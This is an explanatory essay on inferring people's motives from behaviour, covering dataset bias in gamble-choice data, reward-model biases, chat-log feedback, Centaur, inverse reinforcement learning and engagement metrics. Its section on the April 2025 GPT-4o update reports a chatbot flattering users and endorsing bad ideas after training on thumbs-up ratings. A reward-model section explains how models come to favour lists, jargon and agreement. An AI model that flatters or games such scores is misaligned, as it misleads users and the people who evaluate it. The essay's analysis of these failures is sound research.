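TU Darmstadt's *Dataset bias in machine learned theories of economic decisions* (2024) describes a reanalysis that used a **transfer test**, which means training a model on one dataset and testing it on another collected in a different way. The second dataset came from laboratory experiments in which 446 students at two Israeli universities chose between 150 pairs of gambles. That is too few pairs to train a neural network from scratch, so the researchers first trained it on artificial choices generated by an existing psychological model.

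The network trained on laboratory data had a typical error of about 7 percentage points on new laboratory problems, but about 17 points on choices13k. Networks trained on choices13k also did much worse on the students' choices than on new choices from online workers, although they had learned from far more problems. Every type of model in the reanalysis did best on the dataset it was trained on. This suggests that the larger errors arose because students and online workers behaved differently, rather than from a poor choice of network.

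The datasets shared few pairs of gambles, so the researchers could not compare the two groups' choices directly. Instead they had both networks predict choices for the same pairs and looked for patterns in the disagreements. The payoffs and probabilities alone explained little of the disagreement. Measures of how much better one gamble was than the other explained much more, and the network trained on online workers consistently predicted choices closer to 50–50. The researchers found this pattern using measures from earlier psychological theory; a popular automatic tool for explaining neural networks did not reveal it.

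The difference was clearest in pairs where one gamble **dominates** the other, meaning it is at least as likely to reach any given amount and more likely to reach some. For example, a 60% chance of $10 dominates a 50% chance of $10, so there is no good reason to prefer the second. In nearly all such pairs, students chose the better gamble 84% to 100% of the time, while online workers chose it 62% to 97% of the time.

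The researchers then tried to reproduce the workers' choices by adding noise to the students' choices. In their model, 27.6% of workers guess at random. The rest choose as students do but less consistently, which the model represents by multiplying the log-odds of each choice by 0.62.

Suppose the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will choose A. The odds are 19 to 1, and the logarithm of 19 is 2.94. Multiplying by 0.62 gives about 1.82, which corresponds to a probability of 86%. Mixing in the guessers, half of whom choose A, lowers the prediction to 76%.

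This change cut the laboratory network's mean squared error on choices13k from 0.0269 to 0.0149, closing more than half of the gap between it and a network trained on choices13k itself. Because the change uses only two adjustable numbers, the improvement is strong evidence that the online choices contain extra noise, but weaker evidence that 27.6% of the workers were guessing. The dataset used in the reanalysis contains only the share of choices for each gamble, so nobody can use it to identify the guessers. Peterson and colleagues had removed workers who chose the same side more than 80% of the time, but someone who picks sides at random would usually pass that check.

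The workers also had less practice, making at most ten choices on each pair while the students made 25. Some of the workers' apparent noise could therefore come from inexperience. The two groups also differed in pay and country. Students in a laboratory are not always attentive either, and the reanalysis cites research in which online workers did better than laboratory participants on an attention check.

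### How much of the new theory survives

The noise matters most for the mixture's predictions about dominated gambles. For those pairs, which make up 16% of the full dataset, the mixture doesn't use the curves and predicts the same learned probability every time. If some workers were guessing, this probability combines the choices of attentive people, who nearly always choose the better gamble, with those of guessers, who choose it half the time, so it may describe neither group.

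Guessing explains the differences in the last column of the table much less well, because random guesses move a share towards 50% but not past it. If 70% of attentive people prefer A and a quarter of the sample guesses, A will still get about 65%. The unconstrained network's 2.5-point lead over prospect theory in predicting the majority's choice therefore probably reflects something real about how people compare gambles. Peterson and colleagues found similar results with a new group of participants and 1,000 new problems, though that group worked online too.

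The original authors do not appear to have published a direct reply. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* (2024), still present the 2021 result as a success. They also discuss whether to collect many answers to a few problems, as in the laboratory study, or a few answers to many problems, as in choices13k, and call the best balance an open question. More answers per problem would reduce random error but would not remove the effect of guessing.

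Four of the five people who wrote the 2021 paper also worked on a larger project, under way by 2019, that comes closer to an answer. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) combined machine learning with BEAST, the psychological model that supplied the artificial choices in the reanalysis. They report that the combination predicts choices more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data, and that it works well in experimental settings it was not trained on. If so, theory helps even when data are plentiful. It is less clear which theory to use. Agassi and Plonsky point out that a version of prospect theory won one recent large comparison, while versions of BEAST won two others.

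Researchers still use choices13k to look for new theories. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes a program that searches for short formulas. One of its formulas, in the form of prospect theory, predicts the majority's choice 82.4% of the time, slightly better than the neural network version. This is encouraging, because Reichman and colleagues warn that turning an accurate model into a readable one can be computationally intractable. But a formula fitted to choices13k will also fit its noise, and even a readable formula may not be true of people elsewhere.

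### How a preference model learns a taste for lists

Preference models have a similar problem, with larger practical consequences, because companies use them to train chatbots. People compare two answers to the same question, and the model learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choice:

chance of preferring answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance.

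*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined five features that such models may overvalue: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. The study started with 2,500 comparisons from a dataset behind many leading open reward models. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

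These figures do not show that people like lists or jargon. Someone who knows a subject well may write an organised answer with the correct technical terms, and people may choose it because it is right. The model has no record of their reasons, so it can learn to score the formatting instead of the knowledge.

A moderate imbalance can then become an almost absolute preference. Suppose a model's only input were whether an answer is a list. It would learn to give lists 0.64 extra points, because a lead of that size corresponds to a 65.5% chance of being preferred. If one of two equally good answers were a list, the list would always score higher. A chatbot trained to raise its score could then gain 0.64 points by using a list on any question, even one that doesn't call for one.

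### Testing with edited pairs

To find out what a model has learned, Bharadwaj and colleagues used **edited pairs**, two versions of one answer that differ mainly in a single feature. For example, they had a language model rewrite an answer to add jargon, then rewrite the result to remove it, and compared the two rewrites. Comparing the jargon version with the original would have been less fair, because any rewriting can change the style.

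The researchers tested four reward models and three general-purpose language models acting as judges, with 100 questions per feature. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. The researchers measured how often each model preferred the version with more of the feature, and how often its choice differed from the human majority's.

The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People mostly preferred the lists too, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than the roughly 50% expected by chance.

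Both measurements matter because similar rates can hide disagreement. The reward models and the human judges chose the flattering answer about equally often, but frequently on different pairs. The three language models that acted as judges had a clearer bias, preferring flattering answers roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

That 50% may be too low for real users. The researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and other people judged the answers. It is easy to dislike praise for a stranger's insight, but someone who holds the opinion might enjoy hearing that it is insightful.

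The edits also sometimes changed more than they were meant to. In one of the paper's examples, the short answer says that regular exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version also mentions jogging, cycling and 30 minutes a day. A reader might prefer the longer version for those details and not for its length.

Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on additional edited pairs that labelled the version with more of the feature as the worse one. The average gap between how often models and people preferred the edited versions fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, but disagreement on individual pairs fell only to 32.5%. The corrected models came much closer to people's overall rate of preferring these features, but they still often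 favoured them in pairs where most people did not. Their performance on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same.

This is a useful way to correct a bias that somebody has already identified, but it also depends on the label being right. If a developer marked every list as the worse answer, the model would learn to reject lists that most people in this study preferred.

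### What praise in a chat log means

A company could learn from its users' reactions instead of hiring judges. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied such reactions in conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Examples include "Great job!" and a request to label an axis that the chatbot had left unlabelled.

Praise was a poor guide to quality. In both collections, the messages that led to praised answers were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. The researchers read examples and found users praising the chatbot for going along with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get around the model's safety rules and praised it to encourage more harmful answers. A model trained to produce more praised answers would learn to be easier to manipulate.

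Requests that led to praise had the lowest quality in LMSYS, but in WildChat they were of higher average quality than the others, perhaps because users were pleased to get good answers to difficult, specific questions. The same words of praise can therefore indicate different motives on two websites, and a model trained on both would have to treat them alike unless it could use the rest of the conversation.

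Complaints should be more informative, since users often say what was wrong. Liu and colleagues had a stronger language model write two new answers, one from the original question alone and one from the question and the user's complaint. A reward model given the complaint preferred the answer that used it 48% of the time, so there was no clear benefit. Without the complaint, the reward model preferred that answer 19% of the time.

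That drop probably reflects the judge as much as the answers. An answer that follows a user's correction can look odd to someone who doesn't know about it. The reward model may also have its own biases, like those that edited pairs reveal. Training on the complaints also had mixed results, improving performance on a test of short questions but not on a test of longer, more complex ones.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

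In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. In a follow-up in early May, OpenAI said the update had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the shift towards flattery larger.

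The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a trial with a small share of users suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. Its release checks included no specific test for flattery.

The company had good evidence that users in the trial reacted well to the new version, but concluding that it was better for them was a much larger step. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one answer soon after reading it. A person may like being told that her business plan is brilliant and still wish, a month later, that the chatbot had pointed out the flaws.

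It remains uncertain how much the thumbs data contributed. The same update changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thought that memory made the flattery worse in some cases. OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the thumbs data. Its explanation is plausible, and it was well placed to investigate, but it did not show that the thumbs data alone would have produced the flattery.

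### What language models assume about people

General-purpose language models also come with assumptions about people, which affect any analysis that uses the models to label motives. In 2024 Ryan Liu and colleagues at Princeton asked several models, including GPT-4o, to predict the choices in choices13k. The predictions were too rational, following the average payoffs more closely than people's actual choices did.

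The researchers also gave the models the reverse task of inferring what someone wanted from a description of their choices. The models' answers were close to those of human judges, who also tend to assume that other people choose rationally. A model can therefore agree with people about what someone wants and still predict people's behaviour poorly. Agreement with human judges does not show that the inferred desire is correct, because the model and the judges may share the same mistaken assumption.

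The noise in choices13k makes the first finding harder to interpret. If a language model predicts that 95% of people will choose the better gamble and the dataset shows 76%, the model appears to overestimate human rationality by 19 points. In the worked example above, guessing and inconsistency alone produced the same 19-point gap, so the model could be roughly right about attentive people.

A fairer test would use problems where most people choose the option with the lower average payoff, because random guessing cannot produce such a majority. TU Darmstadt gives a suitable example: many people prefer a certain €100 to a 75% chance of €150, although the gamble pays €112.50 on average. A language model that predicts most people will take the gamble in such cases really is overestimating how closely they follow average payoffs.

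The wording of the question also matters. *SimBench*, which tests how well language models simulate people, tells the model that it is a Mechanical Turk worker in the United States, so the model should predict careless choices too. A model could do well by predicting that some workers will guess, but the result would be little evidence of how the same workers choose a pension.

### Centaur and its critics

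Centaur, published in *Nature* in 2025, is a language model further trained on people's choices in a large collection of psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models in almost all of these experiments. It also did well on harder tests, in which the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or structure, and in some entirely new experiments.

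Centaur's training data include choices13k. When it is tested on new participants from that experiment, it will score better by predicting that some of them will guess. The tests on new experiments are better evidence that it learned something general, though a model can also improve its score on them by predicting habits that people bring to any paid experiment, such as repeating their last answer.

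Critics at Zhejiang University tested whether Centaur was following the tasks by removing the instructions or replacing them with an order to give one particular answer. On some tasks, Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised psychological models did. It must have been using other clues, such as patterns in the participants' earlier choices. Using those clues is legitimate if the aim is to predict the next choice, but it is a problem for anyone who takes an accurate prediction as evidence that the model represents what participants were trying to achieve.

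Another group of critics, led by Jeffrey Bowers at the University of Bristol, reported that Centaur could recall 256 digits, while people can usually manage about seven. This is a good reason to doubt that Centaur reaches its predictions of ordinary choices in the way people make those choices, though it does not make the predictions worse.

### Four checks, in order

**The first check is to test the model on data collected another way**, because this can reveal an artefact that nobody has thought of. New data are not enough if they come from the same website, with the same rules and pay. If the model fails on the new data, something differs, but the failure doesn't show what, so the next step is a more direct comparison. For the gambles, researchers could give the same pairs to students and online workers, with equal pay and practice. With 200 people in each group, a difference between 95%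 and 76% on one pair would have a typical error of only about 3 points. If the difference disappeared, pay or practice would be the likely cause.

If the trained model seems to rely on a particular feature, researchers can test this with pairs of answers that differ only in that feature. As a control, a language model should rewrite answers without changing the feature, because any preference between those versions would have to come from the rewriting. People who do not know the purpose of the test should read the pairs and list the differences they notice. The same method works outside text. For instance, swapping the left and right gambles should not change a prediction about which one people value more.

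**Comparison with a model that uses only the base rates.** The loneliness classifier was less accurate than a rule that flags nobody, and real detectors can fail in the same way. Liu and colleagues used a language model to find feedback in chat logs. In conversations where people had labelled every message after the first, the model was right about whether a message contained feedback 41.6% of the time. By their counts, about 83% of those messages contained feedback, so a rule that called every message feedback would have been right twice as often. That rule can't show what users complain about, but a detector that is no more accurate than the rule should not be used as evidence for a claim about users.

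**Comparing errors across groups can reveal failures that overall accuracy hides.** A model can be 90% accurate overall but right 95% of the time about nine tenths of people and 45% of the time about the rest. The relevant groups may be countries, ages, platforms, or heavy and occasional users. This check is possible only if the data include each person's group, and the version of choices13k in *SimBench* does not. Results for small groups are also unreliable. With 50 people, an accuracy of 50% has a typical error of 7 points. An analyst who compares 20 groups should also expect about one to look unusual by chance.

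Errors for individuals are worth reporting too. Peterson and colleagues fitted both their mixture and a version of prospect theory to each participant. The mean squared error was 0.058 for the mixture and 0.063 for prospect theory, which means typical errors of about 24 and 25 percentage points in how often a person would choose a given gamble. The mixture was better on average, but only slightly better at predicting one person's choices, and both were often far off.

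## Why behaviour alone does not settle the motive

Suppose an analyst's records cover the right people and everything those people saw, nobody answered carelessly, and her model accurately predicts what each person will do next. She has solved every problem described so far, but she may still be unable to say why people act as they do. This is a problem of **identifiability**, which is whether an unlimited amount of the available kind of data could single out one explanation. The two pantry owners with identical records are a simple example.

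### Inferring a goal from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning is a standard method for inferring goals from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer writes a reward function, which scores what happens, and a program learns to act in ways that get a high total score. The inverse method starts with the actions and looks for a reward function under which they would make sense.

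For example, a woman can drive home in 20 minutes on the main road or 25 minutes along the river, and she takes the river road 20 days in a row. An observer considers two goals. Either she cares only about time, or she also enjoys the river as much as she would enjoy saving ten minutes. To compare them, he assumes that she is **noisily rational**, meaning that she tends to pick the better option but sometimes slips:

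chance of choosing an option ∝ e^(β × its value)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At zero she picks at random, and at very high values she always picks the better option. If β is 1 and five minutes are worth one point, she would take the river road on 27% of days if she cared only about time, and on 73% if she enjoyed the river. Her record over 20 days is then almost 500 million times as likely if she enjoys the river as it is if she cares only about time.

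The evidence looks overwhelming, but the calculation assumes that she knows which road is faster. At least three explanations fit her record:

| Explanation | Her goal | How she pursues it |
|---|---|---|
| A desire | Driving by the river, even if it takes longer | She weighs the two roads correctly. |
| A mistake | Getting home quickly | She believes the river road is faster. |
| A habit | Getting home quickly | She started using the river road during roadworks and has not thought about it since. |

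Watching someone in new situations can help reveal her motive if the observer knows how mistakes and habits work. Suppose a driver takes the river road, either because she loves the river or because she wrongly thinks that road is faster. If a navigation app shows her that the main road is faster, she should switch if she was mistaken and stay if she loves the river. But she might also stay because she distrusts the app, so the observer also has to assume that she trusts it.

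The ratings that developers use to train AI systems also reflect both what raters want and what they believe. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a rater comparing two routes for a self-driving car, a short one along a cliff edge and a longer one away from it. A rater who prefers the longer route may care little about speed, or may doubt that the car can stay on the road. In their study, changing human raters' beliefs about the system's abilities changed the preferences those raters stated. A preference model that ignores these beliefs will treat a change of belief as a change in what people want.

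### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how general the problem is. It models a person as a reward function, which represents her goals, and a **planner**, which turns those goals into actions and includes her biases and errors. An observer has to infer both from her actions alone.

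Any goal is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner (the process that turns goals into actions). This is because we can always choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the goal is. For example, a driver who takes the route along the river might want to spend as long as possible in heavy traffic, but have a planner that sends her along the river regardless. The result holds even if the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer cannot help. Without further assumptions, someone who tries to serve her goals cannot rule out doing at least half as much damage as the worst possible helper.

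Scientists often choose between competing explanations by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the goal and the planner. Some absurd explanations are very simple by this measure. One is that the driver has no goals and her planner just lists what she does. Another is that her goal is to do exactly what she does, and she is perfectly good at it. Both need little more than a description of her behaviour, which any explanation must reproduce anyway.

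A realistic explanation of a person's behaviour would probably be longer, because it would have to specify her biases in detail. For example, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

A second argument comes from reversing both parts of an explanation. In the reversed version, the driver wants the opposite of everything she seems to want, and consistently picks the worst way of getting it. This version predicts exactly the same actions as the original and is about as simple, since it adds only two minus signs. We therefore cannot tell a goal from its opposite by preferring the simpler explanation.

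The reversal argument is more convincing than the claim that realistic explanations are longer than absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann label a conjecture and do not prove. Program length also depends on the programming language. But a minus sign is short in any ordinary language, so an explanation with the opposite goal is still about as short as the original, even if the conjecture is false.

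Nobody would take the reversed explanation seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people judge each other's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. These **normative assumptions**, as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, concern what counts as reasonable behaviour. For example, an observer can safely assume that people are better at pursuing their goals than at defeating them, which rules out the reversed explanation. But the observer still can't tell whether the driver loves the river or is wrong about the main road. Asking her helps only if she knows the answer and gives it honestly, because her answer is another action that needs explaining.

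### A user who misreads outcomes

The absurd planners may seem too far-fetched to matter in practice. However, an ordinary and quite mild bias can also be impossible to detect. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, a preprint, study a user who repeatedly chooses between options that each succeed at a fixed but unknown rate. The user may misread the outcomes. If μ is an option's true success rate, u is the chance of noticing a success and v is the chance of mistaking a failure for a success, then:

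perceived success rate = u × μ + v × (1 − μ)

Suppose option A succeeds 80% of the time and option B 50%. The user notices 90% of successes and misreads 20% of failures as successes. The perceived success rate is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 for A and 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55 for B.

A second hypothetical user reads every outcome correctly, but for this user A succeeds 76% of the time and B 55%. Biechy and colleagues prove that any given sequence of choices has the same probability for both users.

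The proof starts with the first round, where both users have the same beliefs and the same rule for choosing. Each draws a success rate for every option at random from their current beliefs and picks the option with the highest rate, so they are equally likely to start with A. If they do, each has a 76% chance of recording a success, the first user after some misreading and the second because that is the true rate. Their beliefs therefore change in the same ways with the same probabilities, and their next choices have the same probabilities too. The same argument applies to every later round.

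As a result, no method that uses only the choices can identify the biased user better than chance. Biechy and colleagues checked this with 10,000 simulated histories of each type. Standard classifiers were right about 50% of the time, and Qwen3-4B, a small language model, was right between 48.8% and 50.7% of the time.

The theorem is narrower than it may sound:

- The observer sees only choices. Someone who could also see the real outcomes would eventually tell the two users apart.
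- The observer does not know the true success rates. If she knew that A succeeds 80% of the time, she could rule out the second user's world.
- The bias is fixed. The chance of misreading an outcome does not depend on what the user already believes.

The last condition excludes confirmation bias, where people discount evidence against what they already believe. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether an observer could detect this bias from choices alone, but they do show that it can be harmful. As a user becomes more confident in an option, they read more of its failures as successes, which makes them even more confident. In a simulation with four options, the best of which succeeded 80% of the time, biased users lost 17 times as much as accurate ones over 1,000 rounds, because many of them stuck with a worse option.

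### When an intervention helps

An observer can detect confirmation bias by interfering. In one test, the observer makes a user choose a favoured option repeatedly and makes it fail each time. An accurate user soon loses faith in the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias counts most failures as successes and keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to classify 95% of users correctly from their next choice. In a gentler version, users chose freely, and the observer made the option fail only when they picked it. This took 27 rounds, but the average accurate user experienced only 9.6 failures.

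The test works only for some biases. If a user misses some successes but never imagines one, v is zero and the user records every forced failure as a failure, just as an accurate user would, so their choices remain indistinguishable. The user in the worked example would count about two in ten forced failures as successes, while an accurate user would count none, so their choices should eventually differ. But Biechy and colleagues do not calculate how long this would take. When confirmation bias was weaker, the gentler test did not reach the same accuracy within 600 rounds.

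This test is unsuitable for a real product. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would frustrate users and could drive them away, and that researchers should never fabricate outcomes. Field experiments without fabricated outcomes give the observer less control over what people experience.

### When more use means less satisfaction

The users in the theorem want only to succeed, but the pantry owner in *The Inversion Problem* wants Doritos and wishes he did not. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* models this kind of conflict in someone browsing a feed, dividing the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a deliberate "system 2".

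Each item has a chance p of appealing to system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next item without deciding to. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan call p the content's **moreishness**. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. While system 2 is interested, it gets an average value of v from each item but gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, there is a chance q that system 2 remains interested.

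A session therefore has two parts. The user first sees 1/(1 − q) items on average that system 2 wants. Then she sees p/(1 − p) more because system 1 keeps going, and each of those costs her W and gives system 2 nothing:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average satisfaction = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

System 2 knows this will happen, so the user stays away entirely if her expected satisfaction is negative. With v at 3 and W at 1, the model gives:

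| Content | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish (q = 0.8, p = 0.83) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Even more moreish (q = 0.8, p = 0.91) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 0 |

The second and third rows both double the average session, but satisfaction doubles in one and halves in the other. A platform that judged by average session length would rate them equally. It would rate the last row higher still, although the user in that row gets nothing from her visits and would quit if the content became any more moreish.

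The full distribution of session lengths would distinguish the second row from the third, because very short sessions are more common in the second. But in this model, swapping p and q leaves the probability of every session length unchanged, so no amount of data on session length could reveal which value is which. If q is 0.75 and p is 0.5, the user wants four items, sees one extra and has a satisfaction of 7. After the swap, she wants two, sees three extra and has a satisfaction of 1.

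A survey could tell the two users apart by asking how much they had wanted to watch. One would say four items and the other would say two. This assumes that people can remember and report what they wanted. If they report what they think they should have wanted, the survey will overstate how many extra items they watched. Platforms could also compare satisfaction ratings across sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, under the model this suggests that the content is both valuable and moreish.

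The model shows that long sessions can be unsatisfying, but not how often they are on any real platform. Like *The Inversion Problem*, it treats the deliberate self's preferences as the real ones, which is a normative assumption.

### Decisions that need only part of the answer

An undetermined motive does not always matter. Doubling every score in a reward function does not change which choices it favours, so nobody needs to know the scale. An advertiser who wants to know which road the driver will take tomorrow does not need to know why she takes it, because all three explanations predict the river road unless something changes.

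An observer could give good advice to the user who misreads outcomes, because option A is better than B in both possible worlds, by 80% to 50% or by 76% to 55%. This advice relies on the assumption that the user is more likely to see a success after a real success than after a failure. If the reverse is true, the advice will be wrong. For example, suppose the real success rates are 80% for A and 50% for B, and the user notices only 30% of successes and mistakes 80% of failures for successes. The user would perceive A's rate as 40% and B's as 55%, and an observer who trusted the user's choices would recommend B, which succeeds 30 percentage points less often. Such severe misreading is unlikely when outcomes are obvious, so the assumption is usually reasonable.

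Session length can also be a good guide to satisfaction. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan prove that maximising it gives nearly the best possible satisfaction if no content is very moreish and all content is about equally valuable. Suppose p never exceeds 0.05, the value of content stays within 0.1 of 3, and the most satisfying content produces sessions of ten items. Their formula limits the loss to about 2.2 points out of roughly 20. But if a platform makes these assumptions when its content is in fact very moreish, it could end up in the last row of the table, where satisfaction is zero.

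### What assumptions about people cost when they are wrong

Inferring motives usually requires stronger assumptions, including one about which options people had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because she was effectively unable to judge a cheaper one on its merits. A robot that assumes she compared the two properly will infer that she likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, a wrong assumption about the options leads an observer to infer the opposite of what someone wants. Some errors do much less harm, so it may be possible to choose assumptions that do little damage when they are wrong.

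Other assumptions come from psychology. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss programs that learn to read X-rays from radiologists' diagnoses. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, so a program that copies their diagnoses also copies the effects of fatigue. If the data included how long each radiologist had been working, a developer could give less weight to late diagnoses. But if difficult cases tend to arrive late in the day, the program would then learn less from the cases where it needs the most help.

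The most common assumption is noisy rationality, which means that people pursue their goals but make random errors. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, such as optimism and short-sightedness, and tried to infer their goals from their actions. Treating systematically biased people as noisily rational sometimes gave worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess.

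Short-sightedness can be mistaken for a preference. Suppose someone walks to a small reward nearby because she does not think far enough ahead to consider a large one further away. An observer who assumes that she considered both will conclude that the large reward is not worth much more to her than the small one. If she does this every day, he will become more certain of that conclusion.

Inferring people's goals may not require a perfect model of their behaviour. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still worked better than assuming noisy rationality. Hong and Bhatia (2022) found, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, that some small errors in a model of human behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred goal. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the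 goal is at most proportional to the error in the model, so a more accurate model should lead to better inferences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out which errors several popular models can tolerate, but concludes that it will never be realistic to remove all ambiguity, except perhaps in very narrow settings.

Irrational behaviour can even reveal more about a person's preferences than rational behaviour, if the observer knows how the person is irrational. A perfectly rational person who prefers tea to coffee always chooses tea, whether the preference is slight or strong. A noisily rational person sometimes chooses coffee, but less often when the preference for tea is stronger, so the observer can estimate its strength from how often they choose each drink. With β at 1, they choose tea 62% of the time if they value it half a point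 more than coffee, and 88% of the time if they value it two points more.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible goals, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned far ahead merged between two other cars whatever their goal was, so an observer could only guess the goal. Short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. An observer who knew that the drivers were short-sighted could typically give the true goal a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for a guess. An observer who didn't know this could easily misread the overtaking.

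These results come almost entirely from simulated people, because checking an inferred goal requires knowing the true one. Chan and colleagues knew the true goals because they had chosen them. With real people, they would first have to infer the true goals from what people do or say, which would require the same kinds of assumptions they were trying to test.

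## Testing whether a motive is real

Nobody can check an inferred motive against the true one, but a real motive and its rivals often predict different behaviour when something changes. If people click on grim news, for example, a researcher can change the other stories on the page, ask readers later whether they wanted the story, make the click cost something, or repeat the study with different people. Each source of a pattern has its own typical results:

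| Source of the pattern | The options change | People answer after reflection | The act costs more | Researchers sample another population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real motive | People look for another way to satisfy it. | Most say they want it, if they know their reason and will admit it. | Fewer people do it, but those who want it most still pay. | The pattern appears wherever people share the motive. |
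| Habit | The act continues while its trigger remains and fades when the trigger goes. | Many give no reason, or say they would rather stop. | Even a small interruption, such as an extra screen, cuts the act sharply. | The pattern is strong among long-time users and weak among newcomers. |
| Exposure | People switch to whatever the page now shows first or most often. | They care little which option they get. | Most people take the next easiest option. | The pattern follows the layout, whoever the users are. |
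| Selection | The people in the record act as the motive predicts. | They say they want it. | Many of them still pay. | The pattern shrinks or disappears. |
| Careless responding | Answers follow the position of an option, not its content. | Answers change when the same person answers again. | Answers improve if mistakes cost money. | The pattern varies with how researchers recruit, pay and screen people. |

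These are tendencies, and several sources can operate at once. Someone may start reading the news for a reason and continue out of habit. Selection differs from a real motive only in the last column, because the people in the record do have the motive and the mistake is to attribute it to everyone else.

### Do people want negative news?

Upworthy, a news website famous for clickbait, ran thousands of experiments on its readers between January 2013 and April 2015. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, and the site showed each visitor one at random. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) uses 12,448 of these experiments to test whether negative words such as "wrong", "bad" and "awful" attract clicks. The experiments covered 53,699 headlines, which readers saw more than 205 million times.

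In relative terms, each negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or about three extra clicks for every 10,000 showings.

The effect is small, but it passed a strong test. The competing headlines were for the same story, and random assignment gave each one the same kind of reader and the same chance of attention, so neither selection nor exposure can explain why one beat another. Robertson and colleagues also committed to their hypotheses and methods before they received the main data, and two other lists of emotional words gave similar results.

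However, Upworthy randomised whole headlines, not single words. In one experiment, a headline ending "it still crushed me" had a click rate of 1.10%, while another, which called a girl's remarks about cartoons "incredibly troubling", had 0.66%. Each contains one negative word, so something else made the difference. It may have been curiosity, because the first headline doesn't reveal what was so crushing. *When curiosity gaps backfire*, which uses the same archive, notes that Upworthy was known for such headlines. If editors tended to use negative words in headlines that also withheld information, curiosity accounts for part of the 2.3%. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for headline length and complexity, but not for how much information each headline withheld.

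The results for particular emotions also count against the idea that readers simply like bad news. Psychologists often explain attention to negative information as a way of spotting threats, and Robertson and colleagues predicted that words linked to fear, anger and sadness would raise clicks. Only words linked to sadness did. Words linked to fear lowered clicks, and words linked to anger had no clear effect. A word list measures emotion crudely, but if readers had mainly wanted to learn about dangers, words linked to fear should have raised clicks.

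Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only what makes readers click, not whether they want negative news. Readers click before they know what the story contains. A reader may click on a sad headline out of sympathy, or in the hope that the story ends well, and then regret it. The archive records only totals for each headline, so it can't show whether readers were glad they clicked or whether the same people returned for more. Robertson and colleagues say they make no claim about how readers felt. Researchers could run a stronger test by letting readers choose next week's mix of news, or by asking them after they read a story whether they want more like it.

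### When engagement and stated preference disagree

Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users a question of this kind when they compared the platform's two feeds. In February 2023, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each of 806 Americans. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like these.

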